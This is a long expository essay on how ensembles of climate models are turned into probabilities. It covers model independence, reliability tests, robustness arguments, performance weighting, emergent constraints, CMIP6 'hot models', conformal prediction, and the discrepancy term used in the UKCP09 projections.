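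### Two accounts of what an ensemble samples

It is hard to define independence between models without first saying what the ensemble is a sample of. Jebeile and Crucifix offer two accounts.

On one account, a climate model is a combination of modules, such as an atmosphere, an ocean and sea ice, each with its own parameterisations. The population is the set of all possible combinations, and the ensemble is a sample from it. With the population defined this way, a statistician could describe each model by a list of numbers recording its components and parameter values, assume that two models with the same cloud scheme will probably have similar climate sensitivities, and choose the next model to run from an unexplored part of the population.

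In practice, modellers can't build climate models this way. When they couple a respectable ocean module to a respectable atmosphere module, the combined model often performs poorly, and may be numerically unstable or drift away from a realistic climate. The first coupled models needed an artificial flow of fresh water into the ocean to keep its circulation acceptable. The modules exchange data throughout a run, and modellers have adjusted each one to suit the others, so replacing one can disrupt the rest. Someone has to judge which combinations are good enough. No algorithm can settle this in advance, because it depends on which observations matter for the purpose and how closely the model should match them.

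Jebeile and Crucifix's other account treats a model as the product of many expert judgements about which processes to represent, which older code to keep, how much tuning to allow and when to stop testing. An ensemble is a sample of modelling teams' judgements. This describes actual practice better, and it helps to explain why scientists place more trust in a model that a team has tested and taken responsibility for than in an untested assembly of parts. But it provides no population from which to draw a random sample.

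The two accounts suggest different remedies for shared error. If models are collections of modules, a centre could reduce the dependence by replacing a widely used component. If they are collections of judgements, new code may not help much when the people who write it have the same training and idea of what a good simulation looks like. Jebeile and Crucifix think ensemble designers need both accounts. They suggest deliberately including models that rest on competing representations, such as different numerical methods that modellers consider equally valid.

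### Testing the spread against the observed climate

The two readings of an ensemble imply very different chances that reality will fall outside the range of the models. Suppose there are 30 models. If their errors are independent and each model is equally likely to be too high or too low, reality falls outside the range only when all 30 err in the same direction, which has a probability of about two in a billion. If reality is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the models, it should fall outside the range two times in 31, or about 6 percent of the time.

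Annan and Hargreaves tested this for CMIP3 in 2010. They had only one present-day climate to compare with the models, so they used places as their cases instead of days. They compared maps of the average climate with observations, checked whether the rank histogram was flat, and concluded that the ensemble was reasonably reliable on large scales. In a blog post about the test, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), they add that the ranges based on exchangeability are "not completely horrible", unlike the range from the truth-centred reading. The result is good evidence against treating the models' errors as independent, but weaker evidence for exchangeability. Neighbouring places are not independent tests, so the histogram would reveal only fairly large faults.

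*Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model* (2008) reports a much less favourable result for the same generation of models. It examined summer temperatures (June to August) from 1971 to 1990 in 18 simulations, which gave 360 simulated summers at each grid point. A reliable ensemble should put about a third of its summers below the temperature that marks off the coldest third of observed summers. Only 16 percent of the globe had a share between 0.247 and 0.425, the range the paper counted as close enough. In many parts of the northern hemisphere the share was above 0.7, so the simulated summers there were far too cold.

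The results differ largely because the tests measure different things. Annan and Hargreaves pooled the whole map, so an ensemble that is too cold in one region and too warm in another can still have a flat histogram. In the 2008 test, regional errors could not offset each other this way. That test was also very strict. The 20 summers from one model share that model's bias, so they aren't 20 independent results, and even an ensemble that was exchangeable with reality could fail in many places. Still, someone planning for the summers of one region would be unwise to rely on a global histogram.

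Any test on the present climate faces a more general objection, which is that modellers adjust their models to match that climate, often using the same observations that others later use to evaluate them. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that a new generation of models may therefore look better because it is better tuned, not because it represents the processes better. They also cite work on CMIP6 which found that errors in cloud amount can offset errors in cloud water content, so the models' clouds had a more realistic effect on radiation than their properties justified. As the climate warms, the two errors may no longer cancel. They also report that a model's performance on past climate correlates only weakly with how much change it projects.

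As Lucarini (2011) notes in *Modelling Complexity*, a model that passes a test on the past may still give poor projections, while failing such a test shows at most that the model isn't reliable enough.

Tests on climates that modellers did not tune their models to match are more informative. The group that tested CMIP3 on the present climate also compared it with reconstructions of the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, and again could not reject the hypothesis that the ensemble was reliable. This counts in the ensemble's favour, although the reconstructions are uncertain and the data sparse.

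Observed trends are more relevant to projections because they show how the climate responds as greenhouse gases increase. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Simpson and others of how well models reproduce the trends that outside influences have already caused. A trend that nearly every model misses could reveal a shared error that is not visible in the ensemble's spread. But there is only one observed climate history, so part of any observed trend may be internal variability. And if researchers compare 30 models with observations for a hundred regions, the observations should fall outside the ensemble's range in about six regions even when the ensemble is perfectly exchangeable with reality. The case for shared error is stronger when the misses are more frequent than that, or when they fit a known physical weakness of the models.

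### From agreement to belief

Many scientists nevertheless treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on it in some form. Philosophers call a result on which many models agree "robust". Suppose that nearly all the models project drier summers in some region. The argument that this supports the projection runs as follows:

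1. Nearly all the models project drier summers.
2. Each model is more likely to project drier summers if they are really coming than if they are not.
3. The models do not depend on one another so heavily that they would agree just as readily on a wrong answer.
4. The agreement therefore makes drier summers more probable.

Anyone can check the first premise by counting how many models agree. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC marked a projected change as a robust signal if at least 80 percent of models agreed on its direction and at least 66 percent projected a change larger than internal variability. Parker points out that the IPCC doesn't claim that such results are especially likely to be true. The IPCC had warned in its previous report that confidence cannot come from agreement alone.

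How much evidence the count provides depends on the other premises. Parker compares the models to voters under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. If 11 voters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time with 11 voters and about 2 percent with 101.

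Most good models can be wrong on a particular question. For example, the real change in rainfall might be just above the threshold for a significant change, while most models represent some minor process in a way that puts their estimates just below it. Those models will give the wrong answer about whether the change is significant, even though each is nearly right about the amount. Parker notes that such questions are not always easy to identify in advance.

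Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concluded that agreement among climate models does not show that a prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She considered "interesting" hypotheses, which scientists want to investigate and do not already consider very likely to be true or false. The models all leave out some processes that may matter, and they share simplifications that nobody has fully justified. Parker argues that nobody knows how strongly the models' results support a hypothesis, though she doesn't argue that they count against it.

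Lloyd defends robustness by using agreement among models to support a causal component they share. Her main example is a set of 14 models whose 58 simulations of the twentieth century all produced warming in its later decades. The models differ in many details, but all include the effect of greenhouse gases on radiation, which Lloyd calls their causal core. Three things together support this core: the simulations match the warming that occurred, separate observations and experiments support the models' individual assumptions, and the models still produce warming when other assumptions vary. A shared component is a problem for someone who wants independent estimates of a number, but Lloyd's argument requires one because it is what she wants to confirm.

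This makes a strong case that greenhouse gases caused the warming, but it doesn't show that the models correctly predict how much warming is to come. Lloyd separates explanation from prediction and compares the situation with measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case but predicts illness poorly, because many exposed people never fall ill.

Agreement between generations of models can support a projection more directly. Newer models include processes that older ones left out and correct some of their mistakes. If the two generations produce similar projections, those particular omissions and mistakes probably didn't matter much. Knutti and Sedláček made this argument in 2013 after comparing CMIP3 with CMIP5. It works because the newer models could have produced different projections if the old omissions had been important. It doesn't rule out errors caused by a process that both generations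 omit.

In later work, Parker adds a way to judge the models' competence from the pattern of their agreement. Suppose we ask the same kind of question at many locations, such as whether summer rainfall will decrease. If the models are only about as reliable as a coin toss, they will usually split fairly evenly. Near-unanimity at almost every location therefore suggests that they are either very reliable or very unreliable. If we already had good reason to think the first far more plausible, the agreement is strong evidence that the models are very reliable, and hence that their majority answers are right.

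The method requires models of similar quality and an effective number of at least about six. Parker is unsure how often climate models meet these conditions. A shared error could also produce near-unanimity, so the method depends on having ruled out very unreliable models on other grounds. She observes that strong agreement currently occurs mostly on questions that scientists could already answer confidently without the latest models.

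In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that critics have blamed the models for a fault in agreement as a measure. He first asks whether climate sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and supposes that ten models all give values inside that range. Suppose also that each model is 1.5 times as likely to do so if the true value is inside the range as if it is outside. If the models were independent, their agreement would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely if the true value is inside. To allow for dependence, Dethier supposes that a true value outside the range would explain the similarity of the models' results five times as well as one inside it. Dividing 58 by 5 still leaves a ratio of about 12 to 1, so someone who started at 50 percent should now be more than 90 percent sure that the true value is inside the range.

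Dethier admits that these numbers are arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to how much dependence between the models is assumed. If the ten models were worth only two independent ones, the odds would be 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the probability would rise from 50 to 69 percent. The agreement would still be evidence, but few people would call it decisive. His argument gives good grounds for thinking that agreement usually points in the right direction, but much weaker grounds for saying how much it should change anyone's confidence.

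He also argues that agreement among models could count against a claim only if the models were worse than chance, which years of testing would probably have revealed. In support he cites a finding that models tend to disagree more where their errors are larger, the opposite of what one would expect if they usually agreed on falsehoods. But that finding rests on comparisons with the observed climate, to which modellers had tuned the models, so it is less reassuring about processes that become important only in a warmer world.

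Dethier's main claim is that agreement among models is of little use for choosing between overlapping answers, even if the models are excellent. If every model gives a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, then every model also gives one between 1 and 5 °C, so their agreement cannot help anyone choose between the two ranges. Much of current climate research involves this kind of choice, because it tries to determine which range is best.

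In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin used agreement among thirteen methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. He understood the methods well enough to put limits on the error of each, so he could look for the one range of values compatible with all of them. Nobody can yet put similarly tight limits on the error of a climate model.

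The five models that omit a feedback estimate sensitivity at 2.6 to 3.4 °C, while the true value is 3.7 °C. All five agree that sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, which is correct, and also that it is between 2.5 and 3.5 °C, which is false. Agreement ignores where in a range the results fall, so Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the whole distribution of the models' results. These methods can support a narrow range over a wide one, but assigning a probability to the narrow range requires an assumption about how strongly the models' errors correlate.

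## Weighting models to get probabilities

To turn an ensemble into probabilities, scientists have to decide how much weight to give each model. Most studies weight all models equally, according to Katzenberger and colleagues. Each of N models gets a weight of 1/N, the best estimate is the plain average, and the probability of an outcome is the share of models that project it.

Equal weighting assumes that every model is equally likely to be right and adds the same amount of new information. Both assumptions are doubtful, since some models reproduce the observed climate much better than others and many share components. But the equally weighted average of many models often matches the observed climate better than individual models do, and equal weighting keeps researchers from choosing weights to get a result they prefer. Researchers who use unequal weights therefore have to show that those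 weights do better.

### Weights for performance and independence

Knutti, Sanderson and others developed a scheme that gives a model more weight if it simulates the past well and less if it resembles other models in the ensemble. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied it to CMIP6. The weight of model i is

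w_i = exp[−(D_i/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(S_ij/σ_S)²])

where the sum runs over every other model j.

D_i is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and the observations. The numerator is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. S_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. A near copy of model i adds almost 1 to the denominator and a very different model adds almost nothing, so the denominator roughly counts how many times model i appears in the ensemble. The constant σ_D sets what counts as far from the observations, and σ_S sets what counts as close to another model. Researchers then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

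Suppose models A and B are near copies that project 4.4 and 4.6 °C of warming, while model C projects 3.0 °C. A and B are 0.2 σ_S apart, and C is 2 σ_S from each. A and B are each 1 σ_D from the observations, and C is 0.5 σ_D from them. For model A, the numerator is e^(−1) = 0.37 and the denominator is 1 + e^(−0.04) + e^(−4) = 1.98. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Model | Warming (°C) | Numerator | Denominator | Numerator ÷ denominator | Final weight |
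|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| B | 4.6 | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the average is 4.0 °C. Correcting only for the copying gives A and B about a quarter of the weight each and lowers the average to 3.8 °C. Adding the performance term lowers it further, to 3.5 °C.

The weighted average always lies within the range of the models, because the weights are positive and add up to 1. Weighting also cannot remove an error that all three models share. Suppose all of them omit a feedback that will add 0.7 °C but has had no noticeable effect so far. The omission doesn't change their distances from the observations, so it doesn't change the weights, and the weighted average is 0.7 °C too low.

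### Choosing the distances

The formula doesn't specify which observations the models should match. Brunner and colleagues used five maps for 1980 to 2014: the patterns of temperature and of air pressure at sea level, the year-to-year variability of each, and the temperature trend. The trend predicts future warming best across the models, but internal variability affects it so strongly that trends differ about as much between runs of a single model as between different models. They therefore gave the trend half the total weight and divided the other half among the remaining four maps. Using several measures also makes it less likely that a model scores well by luck.

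A small σ_D gives a few models nearly all the weight, which produces a narrow range. σ_D was set by treating each model in turn as the real climate and using the others to predict its future. The chosen value was the smallest for which 80 percent of the models treated this way fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections. σ_S was set using initial-condition ensembles, whose members are copies of the same model, so the distances between them show how close copies should be.

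Brunner and colleagues checked the independence term by entering one run of an existing model as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, which has no close relatives in the ensemble, the original's weight fell by almost half, close to what the formula implies for an exact copy. The same test reduced the weight of a German model with several relatives by only about 20 percent, and some of those relatives lost weight too.

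The scheme gave the best performer of 33 CMIP6 models about four times an equal share of the weight, and each of the three worst less than a twentieth of an equal share. Under a very high emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C, with a 66 percent range of 3.1 to 4.6 °C. That range was 13 percent narrower than with equal weights, and the 90 percent range was 30 percent narrower. Under a low emissions scenario, the average fell by only 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C. In both scenarios, weighting lowered the top of the range but hardly changed the bottom.

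The best evidence that the weights help comes from a test on the previous generation of models. Brunner and colleagues treated each of 27 CMIP5 models in turn as the real climate, weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched its simulated past, and compared the weighted forecast with its simulated future. They left out CMIP6 models directly related to the one they were predicting. The typical forecast improved by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the scenario and period, on a score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable width. In about 15 percent of cases, the weights made the forecast worse, by up to about 25 percent. For example, when the Japanese model MIROC-ESM was treated as the real climate, the weights lowered the projected warming, but MIROC-ESM warmed more than the unweighted average.

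But in this test a climate model always stands in for reality. If CMIP5 and CMIP6 models share a mistake, the stand-in has it too, and the forecast looks better than it is. *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026), which tests a machine-learning method on held-out CMIP6 models, acknowledges that such experiments cannot reveal biases shared across models. The next phase, CMIP7, was still to come when Katzenberger and colleagues published their guidelines in May 2026. Its models will provide new stand-ins, but the same limitation will apply.

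### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint uses a relation that holds across models between something scientists can observe today and a future change. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, for example, reports that CMIP6 models with a larger warming trend from 1970 to 2014 tend to project more warming this century. Researchers fit a line to the models:

future warming = a + b × past trend + remainder

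They then put the observed trend into the equation and read off the future warming. If the correlation between the two quantities across the models is r, and if the observed trend is known exactly, the standard deviation of the projection shrinks from s to

s × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 60 percent of the original spread. Uncertainty in the observed trend adds back some of the spread that was removed, and this uncertainty is considerable when the trend covers only a few decades.

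Unlike weights, the constraint can give a prediction outside the range of the models, because its line can be extended beyond them. If the real climate has warmed faster than any model, the equation predicts more future warming than any model does. However, the line may not hold outside that range.

The calculation estimates the remaining uncertainty from the scatter of the models around the line, so it misses any error that all the models share, which moves the whole line without changing the scatter. In the earlier example, five models estimate climate sensitivity at 2.6 to 3.4 °C and omit a feedback that brings the true value to 3.7 °C. Suppose the feedback has not yet affected the climate, and an observation with a correlation of 0.8 points to the middle of the ensemble. The standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.19 °C, and the 5 to 95% range narrows from about 2.5–3.5 °C to 2.7–3.3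 °C. The average is no closer to the true value, which was 2.2 standard deviations away and is now 3.7 standard deviations away.

A relation may also arise by chance. With 30 independent models, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation stronger than 0.36 in either direction about one time in twenty, so a researcher who tries a hundred observable quantities should expect about five such results. Near copies of a model increase the risk because they fall close together on the graph and look like separate confirmations. A physical explanation worked out before anyone looks at the correlation gives some protection against both problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the models represent the process correctly.

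Katzenberger and colleagues warn that emergent constraints can produce overconfident projections. One safeguard is to predict the warming of models left out of the fit and include the resulting errors in the range. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) did this with a fast statistical emulator of climate models. For 2081–2100 under a very high emissions scenario, its 5 to 95% range was 4.46 to 6.78 °C above 1850–1900, and even the low end was above the IPCC's central estimate. The paper's ranges were no narrower than those the IPCC had assessed, and it doesn't present them as calibrated predictions for the real world.

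### The hot models of CMIP6

The CMIP6 results tested these methods in practice, because some of the new models warmed much faster than most of their predecessors. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather writes in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* that about 20 percent of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity of 5 °C or more. According to *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), researchers have attributed the higher values to stronger warming feedbacks from clouds and to how the models represent aerosols, the fine particles that affect sunlight and clouds.

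The hot models had improved in some ways, since CMIP6 models represented ice, water and clouds in more detail than models in earlier phases had. Hausfather and colleagues expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but until then a single improvement can change how strongly a model responds to warming. If an older model had two errors that offset each other, correcting only one could make its sensitivity less accurate.

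Brunner and colleagues' weighting reduces the influence of these models. They compared the weights with the transient climate response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. This is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans have not finished warming, and it is more relevant to this century. Every model with a response above 2.5 °C received less weight than it would have under equal weighting, and four of the five lowest-ranked models were in that group. The table shows the 66 percent ranges they report from their own work and other studies.

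| Basis of the estimate | Transient climate response (°C) |
|---|---|
| IPCC's 2013 report, drawing on CMIP5 | 1.0–2.5 |
| CMIP6 with equal votes | 1.6–2.5 |
| CMIP6 with performance and independence weights | 1.6–2.2 |
| Emergent constraint, Nijsse and others (2020) | 1.3–2.1 |
| Emergent constraint, Tokarska and others (2020) | 1.2–2.0 |
| Several lines of evidence, Sherwood and others (2020) | 1.5–2.2 |

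All four estimates that use observations put the top of the range at 2.0 to 2.2 °C, below the 2.5 °C that comes from weighting the models equally. The weighted estimate and both emergent constraints are not independent, because they rely on the same few decades of observed warming. If internal variability made those decades unusually cool, all three would be too low. The estimates agree less about the bottom of the range, which is 0.3 to 0.4 °C lower under the constraints than under the weights.

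Lange (2022) explains in *Too Hot To Be True* that the IPCC's 2021 report stopped treating the temperature projections of all CMIP6 models as equally plausible. The IPCC used evidence from past climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes, and judged that the models projecting the most warming were likely too hot. It combined the climate models with these other sources to produce "assessed" warming projections.

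The advantage of several lines of evidence is that they are less likely to share a mistake. If two estimates have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination of them has the variance

1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so two estimates that are each uncertain by 1 °C give a combined uncertainty of 0.71 °C. A second climate model with the same cloud scheme would add much less. Evidence from the last ice age doesn't depend on that cloud scheme, though turning it into a sensitivity still requires assumptions about how a cold climate differs from a warm one. The gain is smaller to the extent that the lines of evidence share such assumptions.

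### What users should do with the hot models

The assessed projections solved the problem for global temperature, but people who study local effects also need daily temperatures, rainfall and other details, which come from individual models. A researcher who downloads all the CMIP6 runs and averages them again gives the hot models as much weight as the others. Lange points out that impact studies based on CMIP6 therefore find earlier effects, and larger ones by 2100, than studies based on CMIP5. Climate Foresight describes one study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18 °C of warming by 2300, an outcome that it says experts consider extremely unlikely.

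Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they fit other evidence. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, they say they wanted simple ways to keep impact studies from giving hot models too much weight. One way is to organise results by the amount of warming instead of by date. A researcher studies rainfall or heatwaves in the years around the time each model reaches 2 °C, and uses the IPCC's assessed projections to estimate when 2 °C will arrive. The study can then use a hot model's results for a world at 2 °C without relying on its early date for reaching that level.

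This works only if the climate at 2 °C is much the same however the world gets there. Hausfather and colleagues say it largely is, apart from some differences due to aerosols and the rate of warming. Slow processes such as sea level rise, however, depend heavily on how long the world takes to reach 2 °C. Hulme (2022), in *‘Climate alone won’t define future worlds’*, objected that worlds at 2 °C could also differ radically in their economies, politics and technology. His objection concerns the people affected more than the climate, but a study of impacts needs to consider both.

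*Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022), a reply in the same journal, objects to reducing the influence of hot models at all. The 2024 article on climate sensitivity also defends high-sensitivity simulations as a way to explore what would happen if sensitivity were very high.

Past performance is also an imperfect basis for weights, because a model can match observations through offsetting errors, as happened for clouds in CMIP6. A model that exaggerates both the cooling from aerosols and the warming from carbon dioxide could get a high weight and then warm too fast as the air becomes cleaner, while a model that matches the past poorly may be right about a feedback that becomes important only later. Katzenberger and colleagues add that some weighting methods penalise a model for being far from the average, even if nothing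 else is wrong with it. The IPCC left two models out of its third report, in 2001, because their warming was extreme. If the models near the average are there because they share code, such a rule penalises other models for not sharing their errors.

Giving models a low weight also has different consequences from removing them. If the hot models keep 2 percent of the total weight, they barely affect the average, but someone planning for the worst case can still see what they project. Removing them implies that those outcomes are impossible, which the evidence from past warming doesn't establish. Katzenberger and colleagues consider exclusion most justified when a model is known to be deeply flawed. The evidence supports giving the hot models less weight in a best estimate of global warming, but gives much less reason to remove them from a study of risk.

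### Conformal ensembles

Conformal prediction is another way to get probabilities. It sets the width of a range from the errors of past predictions instead of the ensemble's spread. Suppose a formula combines the models into one projection, and 200 months of observations were not used to fit it. A researcher computes the size of the formula's error in each of those months and takes the 181st smallest. The range for a future month is the projection plus or minus that error.

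If the next error is exchangeable with the other 200, then by the same reasoning as for the rank histogram, the chance that it is no larger than the 181st smallest of them is 181/201, or just over 90 percent. This holds even if the formula is poor, though the errors are then large and the range is wide.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that the coverage guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to each kind of case. A 90% range could cover 95% of ordinary months but only 45% of the hottest tenth. The paper also notes that the guarantee does not extend to conditions outside those in the calibration data.

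The method suits weather forecasting because new forecast errors can be measured every day. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that ensembles from machine-learned weather models usually covered too few outcomes, and that a conformal correction brought coverage close to the stated level for forecasts 1 to 15 days ahead. Coverage can fall far below the stated level in other machine-learned simulations too. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), the uncorrected 90% ranges covered between 34 and 87 percent of values, depending on the system and the type of model.

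In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, Harris and Sriver (2024) extended the approach to climate projections. They treated each CMIP6 model in turn as the real climate and fitted formulas to its output from 1940 to mid-2007. They then measured the formulas' errors from mid-2007 to March 2024 and tested the resulting ranges up to 2099. They ranked whole maps of errors instead of single numbers. On artificial data with no trend, the 90% ranges covered very nearly 90 percent of cases. On the climate models, coverage varied from 83 to 98 percent, depending on the variable, the formula and the ranking method. With one ranking method, coverage fell late in the century.

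The guarantee on these ranges holds to 2099 only if the errors of the 2090s are exchangeable with those of 2007 to 2024. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that seasons, trends and the day-to-day persistence of weather all violate exchangeability. Harris and Sriver accept that their method doesn't represent uncertainty about the physics of the climate, and that its ranges could therefore be poorly calibrated in the future. Their test is fairly reassuring about the changes that today's models simulate, but a cloud feedback that every model omits would also be missing from the stand-in climates. If that feedback has not yet affected the real climate, it also didn't affect the errors of 2007 to 2024, which set the width of the range. When Harris and Sriver applied the method to observations, their range for global temperature was much narrower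 than the spread of the models.

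## Correcting for structural error: the UK climate projections of 2009

Neither model weights nor conformal ranges include a term for an error that all the models share. Statisticians call this missing quantity model discrepancy, the difference between reality and a model's output at its best parameter values. The probabilities published in the UK climate projections of 2009 (UKCP09) include an estimate of it.

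### The discrepancy term

If f(a) is the climate that a model simulates with parameter values a, then

y = f(a*) + d

Here y is the real climate, a* is the set of parameter values that gives the best overall simulation, and d is the discrepancy. No further adjustment can remove d, because a* is already the best choice. If a model gives a climate sensitivity of 3.0 °C at its best values and the true figure is 3.7 °C, d is 0.7 °C.

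Nobody knows d in advance, so modellers have to describe it with a probability distribution. They need its average, which is the direction and size of the model's typical error, and its variance. They also need to know how errors in different quantities are related, since a model that is too cold over Scotland will probably have too much snow there too. They need all this for both past and future climates. UKCP09's developers assumed a Normal distribution, which reduced the task to estimating averages, variances and covariances.

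The developers could have estimated the past part of the discrepancy from observations. But they also used observations to decide which parameter values were credible, and using the same evidence twice would have made the projections too confident. For the future part, there are no observations. The developers therefore used other climate models as a substitute for reality.

### From 280 simulations to a local probability

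The Met Office designed the method for the projections, which were for people who had to plan for a changing climate in fields such as transport, healthcare, water resources and coastal defence. The previous set, from 2002, had given them a single estimate for each emissions scenario, with no indication of how likely it was.

*UK Climate Projections science report* (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) explains how the team produced probabilistic projections. They began with a perturbed-parameter ensemble of HadSM3, a global model with grid cells about 300 km across and an ocean represented as a single layer 50 m deep with no currents. The model's atmosphere has 100 or more adjustable parameters. Specialists picked the 31 they thought mattered most and gave a lowest, middle and highest plausible value for each. The team then ran each of 280 versions of the model twice, once with recent levels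 of carbon dioxide and once with double those levels, continuing each run until the simulated climate settled.

Even with only three values each, 31 parameters have about 618 trillion combinations. To estimate results for the untested combinations, the team trained an emulator on the 280 results they had. Its regression equations give a best estimate and a margin of error for each climate variable at any combination of parameter values. This margin is never smaller than internal variability and is typically 20 to 50 percent larger. Before looking at the observations, the team also had to decide how probable each parameter value was. They treated values in the middle 75 percent of each expert range as equally likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at the two ends.

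Next they weighted every version by how well it matched the observed climate. They compared global maps of twelve quantities, including rainfall, air pressure and cloud cover, which they condensed into six main patterns. They added four measures of how surface temperatures had changed during the twentieth century. For a single quantity, the weight of a version is proportional to

exp[−(o − f(a) − m)² / (2(V_o + V_e + V_d))]

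where o is the observation, m is the average discrepancy, and V_o, V_e and V_d are the variances of the observational error, the emulator's error and the discrepancy. Suppose a version is still 2 °C from the observation after the correction for m. If the three variances add up to 1, its weight is 14 percent of that of a perfect match. If they add up to 4, its weight is 61 percent. So the more structural error the team expected, the less they penalised a version for a poor match. The same discrepancy term also widened the projections.

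To estimate the discrepancy, d, the projection team took twelve models from the Met Office and other centres and treated each in turn as the real climate. For each one, they used the emulator to search for the version of HadSM3 that resembled it most, and recorded the remaining differences. Repeating the search from four starting points gave 48 sets of differences, from which they calculated the averages and covariances of d. They required the match to hold for global patterns of both past climate and future change, so that a version would not be chosen because it happened to resemble the other model in one region.

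The correction usually changed the projected monthly temperatures for the UK by no more than 0.5 °C. The biggest change was for Scotland in March. HadSM3 was too cold there and so had too much snow. When carbon dioxide doubled, the loss of this reflective snow exaggerated the warming. The other models did not share this error, so comparing HadSM3 with them exposed it. Together with the weighting and the fuller sampling of parameters, the correction led to a probability of about 15 percent that warming would be less than any of the models had simulated. Murphy and colleagues thought the correction went in the right direction but worried about its size.

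The method failed for one quantity, the heat that evaporating water carries away from the surface. Two of the twelve models often gave results at or beyond the edge of the HadSM3 ensemble, which made the estimated discrepancy very large. The final distribution then gave a significant probability to a decrease that no model had simulated, so the team withheld probabilities for that quantity. They also published none for snowfall or wind speed.

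The 280 simulations show the climate after it has settled at doubled carbon dioxide, but planners need to know when changes will happen. The team therefore ran 17 versions of HadCM3, which has the same atmosphere and a full ocean, from 1860 to 2100, and used them to convert the settled changes into changes over time. They also ran smaller ensembles that varied the parameters of the ocean, the sulphur cycle and the carbon cycle. For local detail, they used a regional model with 25 km cells, taking the conditions at its edges from the global simulations. They then fitted regression lines between the changes in the global model's large cells and those in the regional model's small ones. They had to discard six of the 17 regional runs, which had too many dry days and too little variation in rainfall. In all, UKCP09 used over 400 model projections, according to slides from the Met Office (2009).

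For summers in the 2080s under a medium emissions scenario, the central estimate of warming since 1961–1990 was as high as 4.2 °C in parts of southern England. The method gave a 10 percent probability to warming of less than 2.2 °C there and the same probability to warming of more than 6.8 °C. For summer rainfall in parts of the far south, the central estimate was a fall of about 40 percent, with a corresponding range of 6 to 65 percent.

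The team could not check its probabilities against a long record, as weather forecasters can. Murphy and colleagues define a probability as the degree to which the available evidence supports an outcome, given their method, and say that it will change if the evidence does.

### The case against relying on the probabilities

The most detailed criticism comes from Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*. They accept that human activity is warming the planet and that UKCP09 was valuable research. Their target is the use of its local probabilities as odds on which a planner could bet. The centre of their argument runs as follows:

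1. A planner can rely on the probabilities only if the discrepancy term captures the structural error of HadSM3.
2. UKCP09 estimated that term from the differences between HadSM3 and twelve other models.
3. All these models share some errors.
4. Differences between models do not reveal the errors they share.
5. A planner therefore lacks good grounds for relying on the probabilities.

The second premise describes the method, and the developers accept the third and fourth. Some of the shared errors are easy to identify. Computers limit how finely any model can divide the globe, so the Andes are too low and too smooth in all of them, and chains of small volcanic islands that visibly affect the winds are missing. The models also poorly simulate blocking, a weather pattern in which an area of high pressure stays in place and diverts storms around it. Blocking strongly affects European summers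 and winters.

The estimate goes wrong for the five imaginary models that omit a feedback. Suppose the main model is the one with a sensitivity of 3.0 °C, and adjusting its parameters brings it no closer to the other four. They differ from it by −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 °C, so the estimated discrepancy has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.37 °C. The real discrepancy is 0.7 °C. The estimate would be the same if the missing feedback added 2 °C, because all five models omit it.

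Frigg and colleagues worry less that the distribution is too narrow than that it is in the wrong place, so widening it would only partly address their concern. They compare the problem to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newtonian models. Newton's theory gets the orbit slightly wrong, and measuring how Newtonian models differ from one another would not correct the error.

They also doubt that HadSM3, even at its best parameter values, is close enough to reality for a simple correction to work. Climate models' simulations of average global temperature in the twentieth century differ by as much as 3 °C. In an earlier test on 32 climate variables, 53 versions of HadSM3 were on average 5 to 8 standard deviations away from the observations.

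These are large errors, but a model can be wrong about the present climate and still be roughly right about how it will change. A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high measures a rise of 1 °C correctly. The comparison fails when the error affects the process behind the change, as the excess snow in Scotland did. Users of the projections therefore have to judge how much the errors matter separately for each quantity and place.

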